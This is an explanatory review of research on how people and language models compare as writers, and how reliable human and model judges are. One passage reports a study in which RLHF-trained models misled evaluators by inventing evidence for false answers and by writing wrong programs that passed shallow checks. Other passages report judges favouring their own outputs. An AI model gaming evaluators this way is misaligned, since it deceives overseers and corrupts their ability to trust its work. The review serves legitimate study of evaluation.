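Most of the human "hallucinations" were added information, which may well have been true. Without these additions, the human summaries have 44 hallucinations against GPT-4's 26, down from 151 against 43, and more than half of the 44 come from news and dialogue. For program code, the human summaries do about as well as GPT-4's.

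The human summaries were again of doubtful quality. Pu and colleagues built their news and dialogue sets by the same methods as the older datasets, using newer pages from the same sources. For the Chinese task, they ran English references through Google Translate and had a student correct the result. One summary of a television news programme was three headlines in a row. Another said two people had died at a Disney car park within three months, but the source said several months.

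The paper's title nevertheless made a claim about the whole field. The researchers sampled 100 summarisation papers from the previous three years and found that about 70% mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. They judged that such work no longer had much point. They wanted future references to come from experts, and they recommended replacing ROUGE with tests of whether a summary helps someone do another task, such as answering questions.

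### The reply from 2026

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, using five models current in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Their source texts were much harder than news stories: Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles on one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. The human references included editors' plot synopses, news reports about the papers, and the EU's official summaries.

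For each of 1,820 documents, three crowd workers saw the source and six summaries in random order. They were not told that a person had written one of the summaries. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six overall. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. It led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Four of the five models did not differ significantly from the human summary on conciseness.

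The researchers then used the five models as judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries to limit the effect of self-preference. The models preferred the human summaries to the model-written ones in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than people did. Their choices matched the crowd workers' on 72% to 84% of pairs.

The researchers checked facts with four programs that break a summary into single claims and look for evidence for each one, both in the source and on the web. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four programs used GPT-5.4 to do the checking, so they are not fully independent of each other.

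The style measurements fit what experienced readers notice about model text. People used a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, and they reorganised the material, while the models kept closer to the order of the source. Judges found the human summaries more informative even though they were shorter relative to the source. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found the reverse for variety of vocabulary within a single text. Repeating the same terms, which the models did a lot, may suit summaries of technical documents.

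Finally, the researchers gave the models the text of their own paper and asked for an abstract. The five abstracts contained eight errors in total. Claude's abstract gave the number of style measures as eight instead of seven, and GPT's named Claude as the model closest to the human references when GPT was the closest. All five were fluent, and a reader who hadn't studied the paper would be unlikely to notice the mistakes. The human abstract used for comparison may not be purely human, though, because the researchers used GPT-5.4 to polish the paper's language.

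The size of the human lead depended somewhat on how the researchers prompted the models. In a smaller test on 120 documents, human summaries beat the model's on informativeness 71% of the time when the model had the standard prompt. This fell to 66% when the model first had to list the most important claims and the evidence for them. Having the model check and revise its draft lowered the human win rate on faithfulness from 68% to 64%. Neither method removed the human lead, but all the main results come from a single attempt by each model.

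### Two smaller comparisons

Casola and colleagues also collected ratings in 2025 that seem to favour the models, reporting that model summaries typically scored higher than human ones. They used 48 documents from GUMSum, a dataset covering 12 genres with five human summaries of each document, and added summaries by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two small models anyone can download. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated all nine summaries of each document without knowing their source.

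| | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency with the source | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.48 | 4.26 |
| Average of the four models | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Human summaries | 4.54 | 4.70 | 4.48 | 4.22 |

The averages are more mixed. The models scored slightly higher on how the text reads and people slightly higher on what it says, as in the 2026 experiment, though every gap is about 0.1 or less. The students picked Claude's summary as the best of the nine 17% of the time and a given human summary 9% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. But the human summaries were also slightly less likely than chance to be picked as the worst. Claude 3.5 was probably a little better than the average human writer here, and the other three models about as good. Each summary was a single sentence of at most 380 characters, which left little room for differences in content.

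*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) set a higher human standard by having ten headache specialists each write a 200–300-word answer to a clinical question, with citations. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions after searching a medical database. Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five questions that other specialists had written about. They put the specialist's answer first in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it as the specialist's 64% of the time. Chance would give 25% for both.

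Sonnet scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, against 9.14 for the specialists, and none of the four scores differed significantly. The largest gap was in usefulness, at 7.34 against 8.14, and with only 50 judgements it could still be real. The judges praised the specialists for citing better references and using their clinical experience, neither of which was on the scoring sheet.

### Why the verdicts differ

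| Comparison | Who wrote the human summaries | Source texts | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, first test | nobody, scraped from news sites | news articles | 3 crowd workers per summary | model rated much higher |
| Zhang and colleagues, second test | paid freelancers | news articles | 6 freelancers | even |
| Pu and colleagues | mostly scraped | news, dialogue, code | 2 students per task | models preferred |
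| Casola and colleagues | people following detailed guidelines | 12 genres | 3 students | nearly even |
| Lozano and colleagues | medical specialists | medical research | 10 specialists | specialists ahead, Sonnet close |
| Liu and colleagues | editors, officials, scientists and others | novels, papers, laws, talks, news | 3 selected crowd workers per document | people clearly ahead |

The source of the references has the clearest effect. Replacing scraped references with freelancers' summaries raised human faithfulness from 0.64 to 0.93 without any change in the model, and human summaries went from losing heavily to tying. Casola and colleagues also found scraped references weak. When they scored CNN/DM's references against ten commissioned summaries of each article, the references had lower word-overlap scores than nearly every program's summaries. The human references' loss in the 2023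 experiment therefore mostly reflects the weakness of scraped text.

The 2026 references could have the opposite problem. The reference summary of a conference talk was the abstract of the underlying paper, written by people who knew much more about the work than they could say in the talk. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by paying 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries from the same instructions as the models. With these summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. On the scientific papers, for example, the informativeness lead rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points. This also makes it unlikely that people won only because models had seen the old references in training, since that would help the models.

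The result for novels is harder to believe. Workers had two hours for each book, and some books exceed 100,000 characters. Finishing one that long would mean reading more than 830 characters a minute, which is faster than most people read and leaves no time to write. The rules banned AI tools but allowed outside sources, so some workers may have found a synopsis online.

Liu and colleagues mainly blame the earlier verdicts on asking for one overall preference, which lets a smooth style hide thin content. Their own data don't fit this explanation well, because the win rates of 66% to 90% also come from an overall ranking. Their judges had just scored each summary on four qualities, two of them about content, which may have led them to give content more weight. This is untested, because no group ranked the summaries without scoring them first. The GUMSum students also scored separate qualities,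 and the human summaries still came out only about level with the models' summaries.

Checking facts against the source alone penalises people who add background knowledge. This accounts for most of the human "hallucinations" of 2023, but it matters much less in the 2026 data. When Liu and colleagues switched off the web search, people still led by about 0.06 on four of the five datasets. The models overtook people only on news reports about scientific papers, with an average of 0.74 against 0.69. Journalists explain a discovery by adding facts that the paper's readers would already know, and the checkers counted those facts as errors when they couldn't look them up.

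The number of judges explains less than it seems to. In the 2023 experiment, two judges per task compared each pair of writers on 50 items, giving 100 comparisons and a margin of error of about ten points. That margin is wide, but the models won in all five tasks. Two people per task may still have had unusual tastes. The 2026 team had 167 judges, chosen from 787 candidates because their scores on 20 test documents matched those of an expert in the field, and it dropped anyone whose scores later drifted away from the others'. The judges therefore agreed well, with an alpha of 0.70 to 0.84. This kind of selection removes careless judges, but also people who like a different sort of summary, such as those whose preferences split evenly between the freelancers and the model.

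The length of the source probably matters as well. The news articles of 2022 and 2023 averaged roughly 400 to 800 words. For the scientific papers in the 2026 data, model judges rated human summaries as more informative than the models' summaries, by 0.18 points on the shortest third of papers and 0.54 on the longest. Models had a small lead in coherence on the shortest papers, but people led on the longer ones. A 50-word summary of a short news story requires few choices about what to keep, and an ordinary writer and a 2022 model can both do it well. The people in these experiments were still better at deciding what to include from a novel or a law.

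## Do readers' ratings measure quality or only fluency?

In several of the summarisation experiments, models did slightly better on fluency and people did better on content. A reader who gives one overall score has to combine the two, but content can take much longer to judge. Reading a 200-word answer takes about a minute, which is enough to tell whether it is fluent. If the answer makes five factual claims and each takes four minutes to look up, checking it takes 20 minutes. For a crowd worker on $15 an hour, the reading costs 25 cents and the checking costs $5.

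The difference between quality and fluency mattered less when programs wrote badly, because the same weak programs produced both clumsy sentences and wrong facts. A reader who marked down clumsy text usually marked down the wrong text too. Suppose a reader compares two fluent answers, one correct but a little stiff and the other smoother but with two factual errors. In a quick reading, the reader notices each error 10% of the time, so they notice at least one in 19% of comparisons and then pick the correct answer. In the other 81%, both answers seem correct and the reader picks the smoother one 65% of the time, so the wrong answer wins 53% of all comparisons. A reader with the same taste who checks carefully enough to notice each error half the time would choose the wrong answer in only 16%.

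The choice of readers also matters. In a 2021 experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, English teachers could tell a model's stories from human ones, but crowd workers could not. The crowd workers did better when they saw a model's story beside a human one. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites this experiment and an earlier one that needed trained evaluators working in person as the kind of results that have led some researchers to give up crowdsourcing. The models were weak by today's standards, so the teachers' success may not carry over to current ones. The crowd workers' failure fits what Clark and colleagues found about workers who mostly looked at form.

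### Wrong answers that raters liked

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, came across the problem while testing a cheap way to build a chatbot. They further trained freely available models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

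The researchers also ran standard tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming. The imitation models did no better on any of them than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help. In one example, someone asked how one machine learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both replied with an overview paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

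The researchers conclude that workers without expert knowledge or much time may miss such errors. Another explanation is possible, because the workers judged answers to different questions from those in the factual tests. Many everyday requests, such as drafting a polite email, need little knowledge, and the workers may have been right that the imitation model handled those well. Ratings also rose when the researchers started from a larger model, so the ratings reflected ability to some extent.

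Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, removed this doubt by using tasks with known answers, so they could count the errors evaluators missed. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 word-pieces, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which was correct if it passed every test (34 on average). The answers were judged by 35 freelancers with experience in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the programs by ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which were which.

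| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after | Rise in share of wrong outputs approved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

Training the models led evaluators to approve more outputs in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. When answering questions, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators look for, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators also became more confident when they approved wrong outputs, so asking them how sure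 they were would not have exposed the problem.

The time limits probably explain many of the evaluators' errors. A passage of 5,000 word-pieces is about 3,800 words, and reading it in three minutes would require more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times the normal speed. Evaluators had to rely on the model's argument or search for a few relevant lines. With two possible answers, guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Theirs was 58.5%, so the argument misled them.

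The programming result depends on a reward that the researchers designed themselves because they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators tried about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The result shows what happens when training rewards programs for passing shallow checks. Companies whose raters check more thoroughly should see a smaller effect.

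Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether the problem persists. In a study by Liu and colleagues, current models wrote abstracts with errors that most readers would probably have missed, but the carefully selected judges still preferred the human summaries. So readers can reward content over fluency when researchers select them for that ability and ask them about content.

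### Ratings of short stories

Fiction has no facts to check, so errors can't explain why readers like a model's story. *Bot or not*, by the Villanova University psychologists Sears and Weisberg, reports an experiment in the Cambridge University Press journal Judgment and Decision Making. Many newspapers covered the experiment in August 2026, and Marketplace covered the paper in a 2 December radio report, *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

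In the main experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or an AI, sometimes falsely. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Ratings rose by a further 3% when readers believed a person was the author.

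An experiment with 1,682 readers can measure the appeal of six stories quite precisely, but six stories are too few to judge human and machine fiction as a whole. Even if the two kinds of fiction were equally good on average, the model's three stories would take the top three places in a ranking by appeal one time in 20 by chance. One dull human story could also account for much of a 6% gap.

In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. According to the abstract, they did no better than chance. Il Foglio reports that 39% of guesses were correct in one experiment and 52% in the other, while The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gives only the lower figure. If chance is 50%, 39% is clearly below it, since the 95% interval for 450 guesses runs from about 34% to 44%. Those readers must have noticed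 a difference and interpreted it backwards. This could be because they liked the model's story better and assumed that a human had written the better story. Readers who said they knew AI well guessed more accurately, but readers who said they knew literature well did not.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues got a different result with many more stories. For *I, ChatGPT*, they collected 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT from similar prompts, and 380 people each read one. Readers found the two kinds equally entertaining and novel. But they became less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories, the opposite of what *Bot or not* reported. The researchers attribute the lower absorption to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns, which other researchers have also found in model-edited essays.

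Appel and colleagues' result is the better guide to fiction by amateurs because it uses a larger set of stories. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of story are equally entertaining. With about 190 readers per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least 0.29 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small preference for either side. Students are also easier to match than professional authors.

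In an informal test in August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by established authors and some by an AI, and asked visitors to rate each and guess its source. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that on average they rated the AI's stories higher and couldn't reliably tell AI and human stories apart. Lawrence (2025) wrote that the result was a huge shock to him. The readers were self-selected, and 350 words leave hardly any room for a plot.

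Longer machine fiction seems to be weakest in structure. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports on research into more than 50,000 model-written stories, which over-explained their themes and more often had tidy plots with a single thread. Human stories had more ambiguous moral choices and more complicated timelines. A reader who rates a single short story for enjoyment may well count an explained theme as a strength, because it makes the story easier to follow. Il Foglio reports that readers often find AI stories easier to understand. In the same article, Cameron Jones, one of the researchers behind the Turing test experiments, says that models learn to be average and inoffensive enough to please nearly everyone.

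Sales don't match the ratings. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Sales also depend on covers, reviews and publicity, and people who generate books quickly may spend less on all of these. Still, readers who like a free page of text in a paid survey may not be willing to buy a novel like it.

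### How much the author's identity changes a rating

Readers' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the text. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) separated this effect from the effect of the text itself. They gave each of 647 American adults one of four emails of about 230 words from someone called Alex. The emails were thanks to a friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter for another job, and feedback to a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, a second that Alex had used a chatbot and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about the source. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence.

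| What readers heard about the email | Average impression of Alex (in standardised units) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| it could be either | 0.13 |
| a chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The gap between the second and the last row is 1.69 standard deviations. If you picked one reader at random from each of those groups, the one who believed Alex wrote the email would have the better opinion of Alex about 88% of the time. Readers who weren't told who wrote the email thought as highly of Alex as those who were told Alex wrote it, so they apparently never considered that a chatbot might have written it.

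Zhu and Molnar also estimated how suspicious the uncertain group was. They assumed that its impression is an average of the two informed groups' impressions, weighted by how likely readers think each source is. The implied probability of a chatbot is

(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39),

or a little under 20%. They call such impressions overly positive, because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is not quite fair. The 46% includes people who had a chatbot fix a sentence, whereas the uncertain group was judging how likely it was that a chatbot had written the whole email. Twenty per cent could be a reasonable estimate for that.

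The version published in 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior* adds a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 people (described in Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). The messages now included apologies by text and a dating profile, and the results were the same. Readers who knew about the chatbot assumed that the sender had put in less mental effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two assumptions fully accounted for the penalty. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than others. All the situations were hypothetical, so people might react differently to a real apology from a friend.

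Molnar told Dolan that the experiments measured opinions of the sender and not of the text. This probably explains why labels have a much smaller effect elsewhere, for example on policy arguments, which, unlike apologies, work the same way whoever makes them. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that in experiments by Berg, Raj and Seamans on creative writing, disclosing that AI had written the text lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. In an older American experiment on stories, readers marked down anything with an AI label, even when a person had written it, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (2026) reports that when more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy, a label naming AI or a human expert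 as the author had no effect on how far the messages changed their views.

Researchers who compare models with people usually hide who wrote each text, which is right if they want to measure the text itself. But Zhu and Molnar's result suggests that hiding the source is close to telling readers that a person wrote everything. Blind ratings may therefore overestimate how much people will like a model's email or story when they know a model wrote it.

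### Better ways to collect ratings, and what they cost

Hiring experts is the most obvious repair, but expertise doesn't help much without time to use it. Wen and colleagues paid expert freelancers $1.50 for a wrong verdict and $3 for a right one. At three minutes per question, that comes to $30 to $60 an hour, two to four times what Gudibande and colleagues paid crowd workers. The freelancers still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. Experts are also hard to find in large numbers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a count in which 39% of papers with human evaluation used between one and five evaluators.

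Choosing expert raters for fiction also means choosing whose taste counts. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, creative writing graduates strongly preferred human passages, while general readers leaned towards the models' passages. Neither group was making a mistake that more training would correct. A publisher of popular romance would want general readers' ratings, while a literary magazine would probably trust the graduates.

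Researchers can also ask for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, coherence and relevance instead of one overall score. This worked for Liu and colleagues, whose judges rated models higher on coherence and people higher on content. But raters may let one general impression affect every answer. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of answers moves together, was 0.97 for the ten traits in the emails experiment. That implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between traits. Readers who thought Alex insincere also thought Alex less intelligent and less skilled. The labels caused some of this by pushing all ten ratings in the same direction. Crowd workers also find some qualities harder to judge than others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites research that found usefulness and the absence of repetition very hard for them to judge, and that recommends experts for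 both.

Marking errors takes more effort but is harder to do carelessly. Raters go through an answer sentence by sentence and mark what is wrong, as Gudibande and colleagues did for the machine learning example above. Other people can check the resulting count, and a sentence gets no credit for fluency. The work took 20 minutes per answer in the example at the start, and the raters have to know the subject. They also need a precise definition of an error. Without one, annotators will mark true background information as a mistake, as happened with the human summaries of 2023.

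Showing texts in pairs helped Karpinska's crowd workers, presumably because a human story beside the model's reminded them what a good story looks like. It also removes differences between strict and generous raters, since everyone has to pick one of the two. But it doesn't make hidden errors visible, and Gudibande and colleagues' workers saw pairs and still liked the imitation model's answers. A win rate, the share of comparisons that one writer wins, also doesn't measure whether either text was good. Raters also have to read two texts for each judgement.

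Finally, researchers can measure whether a text helps someone do something. *TuringAdvice* (2020) does this only in part. Each round uses 200 popular requests for advice posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks. For each request, three workers compare a model's advice with a person's, and the majority decides which is more helpful. The workers pass a qualification exam, earn at least $15 an hour and get feedback. But they are third parties who will never follow the advice, so well-written bad advice could still win.

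The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness, because evaluators had to find the right answer after reading the model's argument. After training, approval of the model rose by six points, but evaluators' error rate on the same questions rose by almost 16. Anyone looking only at approval would have chosen the trained model. Tests of this kind need a task with a checkable result, so they suit questions and programs better than stories or condolence letters. For stories, researchers can measure how much readers will give up to keep reading. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* describes an experiment that stopped readers halfway through a story and asked how much of their pay they would sacrifice, and how much text they would transcribe, to read the rest.

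### How many judgements a comparison needs

None of these methods helps if there are too few judgements. Suppose judges truly prefer one writer's texts in a share p of comparisons, and the researchers want to find out that p isn't 50%. If there were no preference, the standard error of the observed share in n independent judgements would be 0.5/√n, so a result is significant when it lies more than 1.96 × 0.5/√n from 50%. For an 80% chance of getting a significant result, p has to lie beyond that threshold by 0.84 of its own standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Solving for n gives

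n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

An 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% requires about 780 judgements, while 60% requires about 195, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the preference and 50%. With 100 judgements, the preference must be about 64% or more to give the same chance of detection. A round of *TuringAdvice* produces 200 majority verdicts, which is enough for 60% but far too few for 55%.

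Researchers also need to work out the sample size when readers rate single texts. Zhu and Molnar calculated in advance that they needed 164 readers per group for a 95% chance of detecting a gap of 0.40 standard deviations. Under the signal detection model, a 55% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. Detecting that gap with 80% probability takes about 500 readers per group, each rating one text.

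These figures assume independent judgements, and judgements by the same person rarely are. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts by one judge, k the number of judges and m the number of verdicts from each. The judgements are then worth only

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 20 judges who each compare 40 pairs, and a ρ of 0.05, which means that the judges' personal preference rates typically lie about 11 points above or below the average. Their 800 judgements are worth about 270 independent ones, and the chance of detecting a 55% preference falls from 80% to about 38%. Asking the same 20 people for more verdicts can't solve this, because the total can never be worth more than k/ρ, here 400. The researchers would need about 58 judges with 40 pairs each. The freelance judges who compared summaries for Zhang and colleagues had steady and opposite preferences, so ρ was probably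 well above zero there.

Paying 58 judges $15 an hour to spend three minutes on each pair of answers would cost about $1,700. If they also spent 20 minutes checking the facts in each answer, the comparison would cost over $23,000.

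## Can language models replace human judges?

A model judge is a language model that rates or compares texts in place of a person. It can cheaply make comparisons that would cost thousands of dollars with human raters. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate the 1,600 summaries in one dataset for about $3.20, and estimated that one human annotator would cost $60. Developers now use model judges to rank chatbots and to supply ratings for instruction tuning, so a judge's bias can affect both which models look best and how later models write.

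### How a model judge works

The judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains the task, the text or texts to judge, and usually a scoring guide. Gao and colleagues kept their guide close to the instructions human annotators had received. The model had to rate four qualities from 1 to 5, and one version of the guide also defined each quality.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual designs. The judge can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, or it can grade a single answer, sometimes with a correct solution for reference. Comparisons reveal small differences, but ranking 20 models takes 190 comparisons per question, while grading them singly takes 20 grades. Single grades are also more likely to shift when researchers change the judge.

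When a language model grades texts from 1 to 5, many texts tie. Because the model computes a probability for every possible next word, researchers can instead average the five grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are 10% for a 2, 20% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 20% for a 5, the grade is 3.8.

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, used the probabilities without asking for a grade at all. They put an instruction to write a fluent and grammatical summary ahead of the article, and measured how probable the model found the summary that followed:

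GPTScore = Σ wₜ × ln p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, prompt),

where hₜ is word t of the summary and every word has the same weight wₜ. If each weight is 1 divided by the number of words, the score is the logarithm of perplexity with its sign reversed. The four words with a perplexity of 3.2 in the earlier example would score about −1.15. To measure relevance instead of fluency, the researchers changed the instruction. They tried this with 19 models on 37 datasets and found that the scores were more reliable with an instruction than without one.

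The method looks unsuitable for comparing people with models. Detectors use low perplexity as a sign of machine text, so a judge that rewards probable text will tend to mark people down for unusual but good word choices. Fu and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 was a worse judge than text-davinci-001 in most settings, although text-davinci-003 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Perhaps this training concentrated its probabilities on the phrasing it tends to produce, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

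### How closely model judges agree with people

Researchers usually measure agreement between grades with a rank correlation, which compares how two judges order the texts. Gao and colleagues used SummEval, a dataset in which three experts had rated each summary. For each article, they correlated several scores with the experts' average. BARTScore is an older program that scores text by its probability.

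| Quality | ROUGE-1 | BARTScore, trained on CNN articles | GPT-3.5 | Single experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Relevance | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Fluency | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.79–0.89 |

The last column overstates the experts' agreement, because it compares each expert with an average of three ratings that includes their own. Three experts whose ratings were unrelated would still score about 0.58 each. GPT-3.5 beat the older programs on this dataset, but two versions of BARTScore beat it on a second one. When picking the better of two summaries, GPT-3.5 matched people's choices 61.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the best older program.

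The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. Gao and colleagues ranked summarisation programs by the model's average scores and compared that ranking with the experts'. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.83 with the basic prompt. It fell to −0.15 when they added definitions and step-by-step instructions, and to about zero when they instead told the model that it was a human annotator. These correlations are noisy because they cover only 16 programs, but a researcher who tried only one prompt would have missed the problem.

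Zheng and colleagues reported much higher agreement between GPT-4 and human judges. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics, each with a follow-up. In a comparison with about 3,000 expert votes, GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time when both named a winner, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Newer judges do not always agree with people so closely. The online notes *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* report that, on complex professional work, a GPT-5-based grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures were highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a person's. Agreement therefore depends on how different the texts are, so figures from different tests can't be compared directly.

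If every comparison has a right answer, each person finds it 90% of the time, and errors are independent, two people will agree 82% of the time. A model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time must then be right 87.5% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the model and the people make the same mistakes. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that longer answers in the MT-Bench data won more often with both GPT-4 and the human annotators. Some of those answers were probably better for being longer, but where both judges like length for its own sake, their shared mistake raises agreement. High agreement shows that a model can stand in for a particular group of raters. If those raters read quickly for fluency, the model will reproduce their faults.

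### Position and length

To measure how much the order of the answers matters, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They gave each judge every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
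| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Claude's preference for the first answer was partly a preference for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants, it favoured the first answer in only 11% of cases and the second in 29%. The test exaggerates the problem in ordinary use, because even people could not always tell the answers apart, and order matters less when one answer is clearly better.

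To test for a bias toward length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new version before the original, so the answer made every point twice. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

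Newer judges still show such biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text were even more vulnerable to padding than to order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

### Preference for the judge's own text

In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so the researchers did not draw a conclusion about whether models favour their own answers.

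Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models grade summaries with the probability-weighted method described above. They then divided the judge's grade for a rival's summary by the sum of that grade and its grade for its own summary. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary 2.0 and its own 3.0, the result would be 0.4, and anything below 0.5 means that the judge favours itself. GPT-4 was also much better than the two weaker models at recognising its own summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. That link doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model may simply write in the manner it rates highly, and would then rate the same text highly whoever wrote it.

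A judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. To rule this out, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 requests from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them from 0 to 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with rival answers whose grades were within a quarter of a point. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

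The rate at which models chose their own answers ranged from 31 percentage points above baseline to 23 points below it. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat was highest, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was lowest, at 19% against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no reliable preference. Models that were better at spotting large differences in quality were not reliably fairer.

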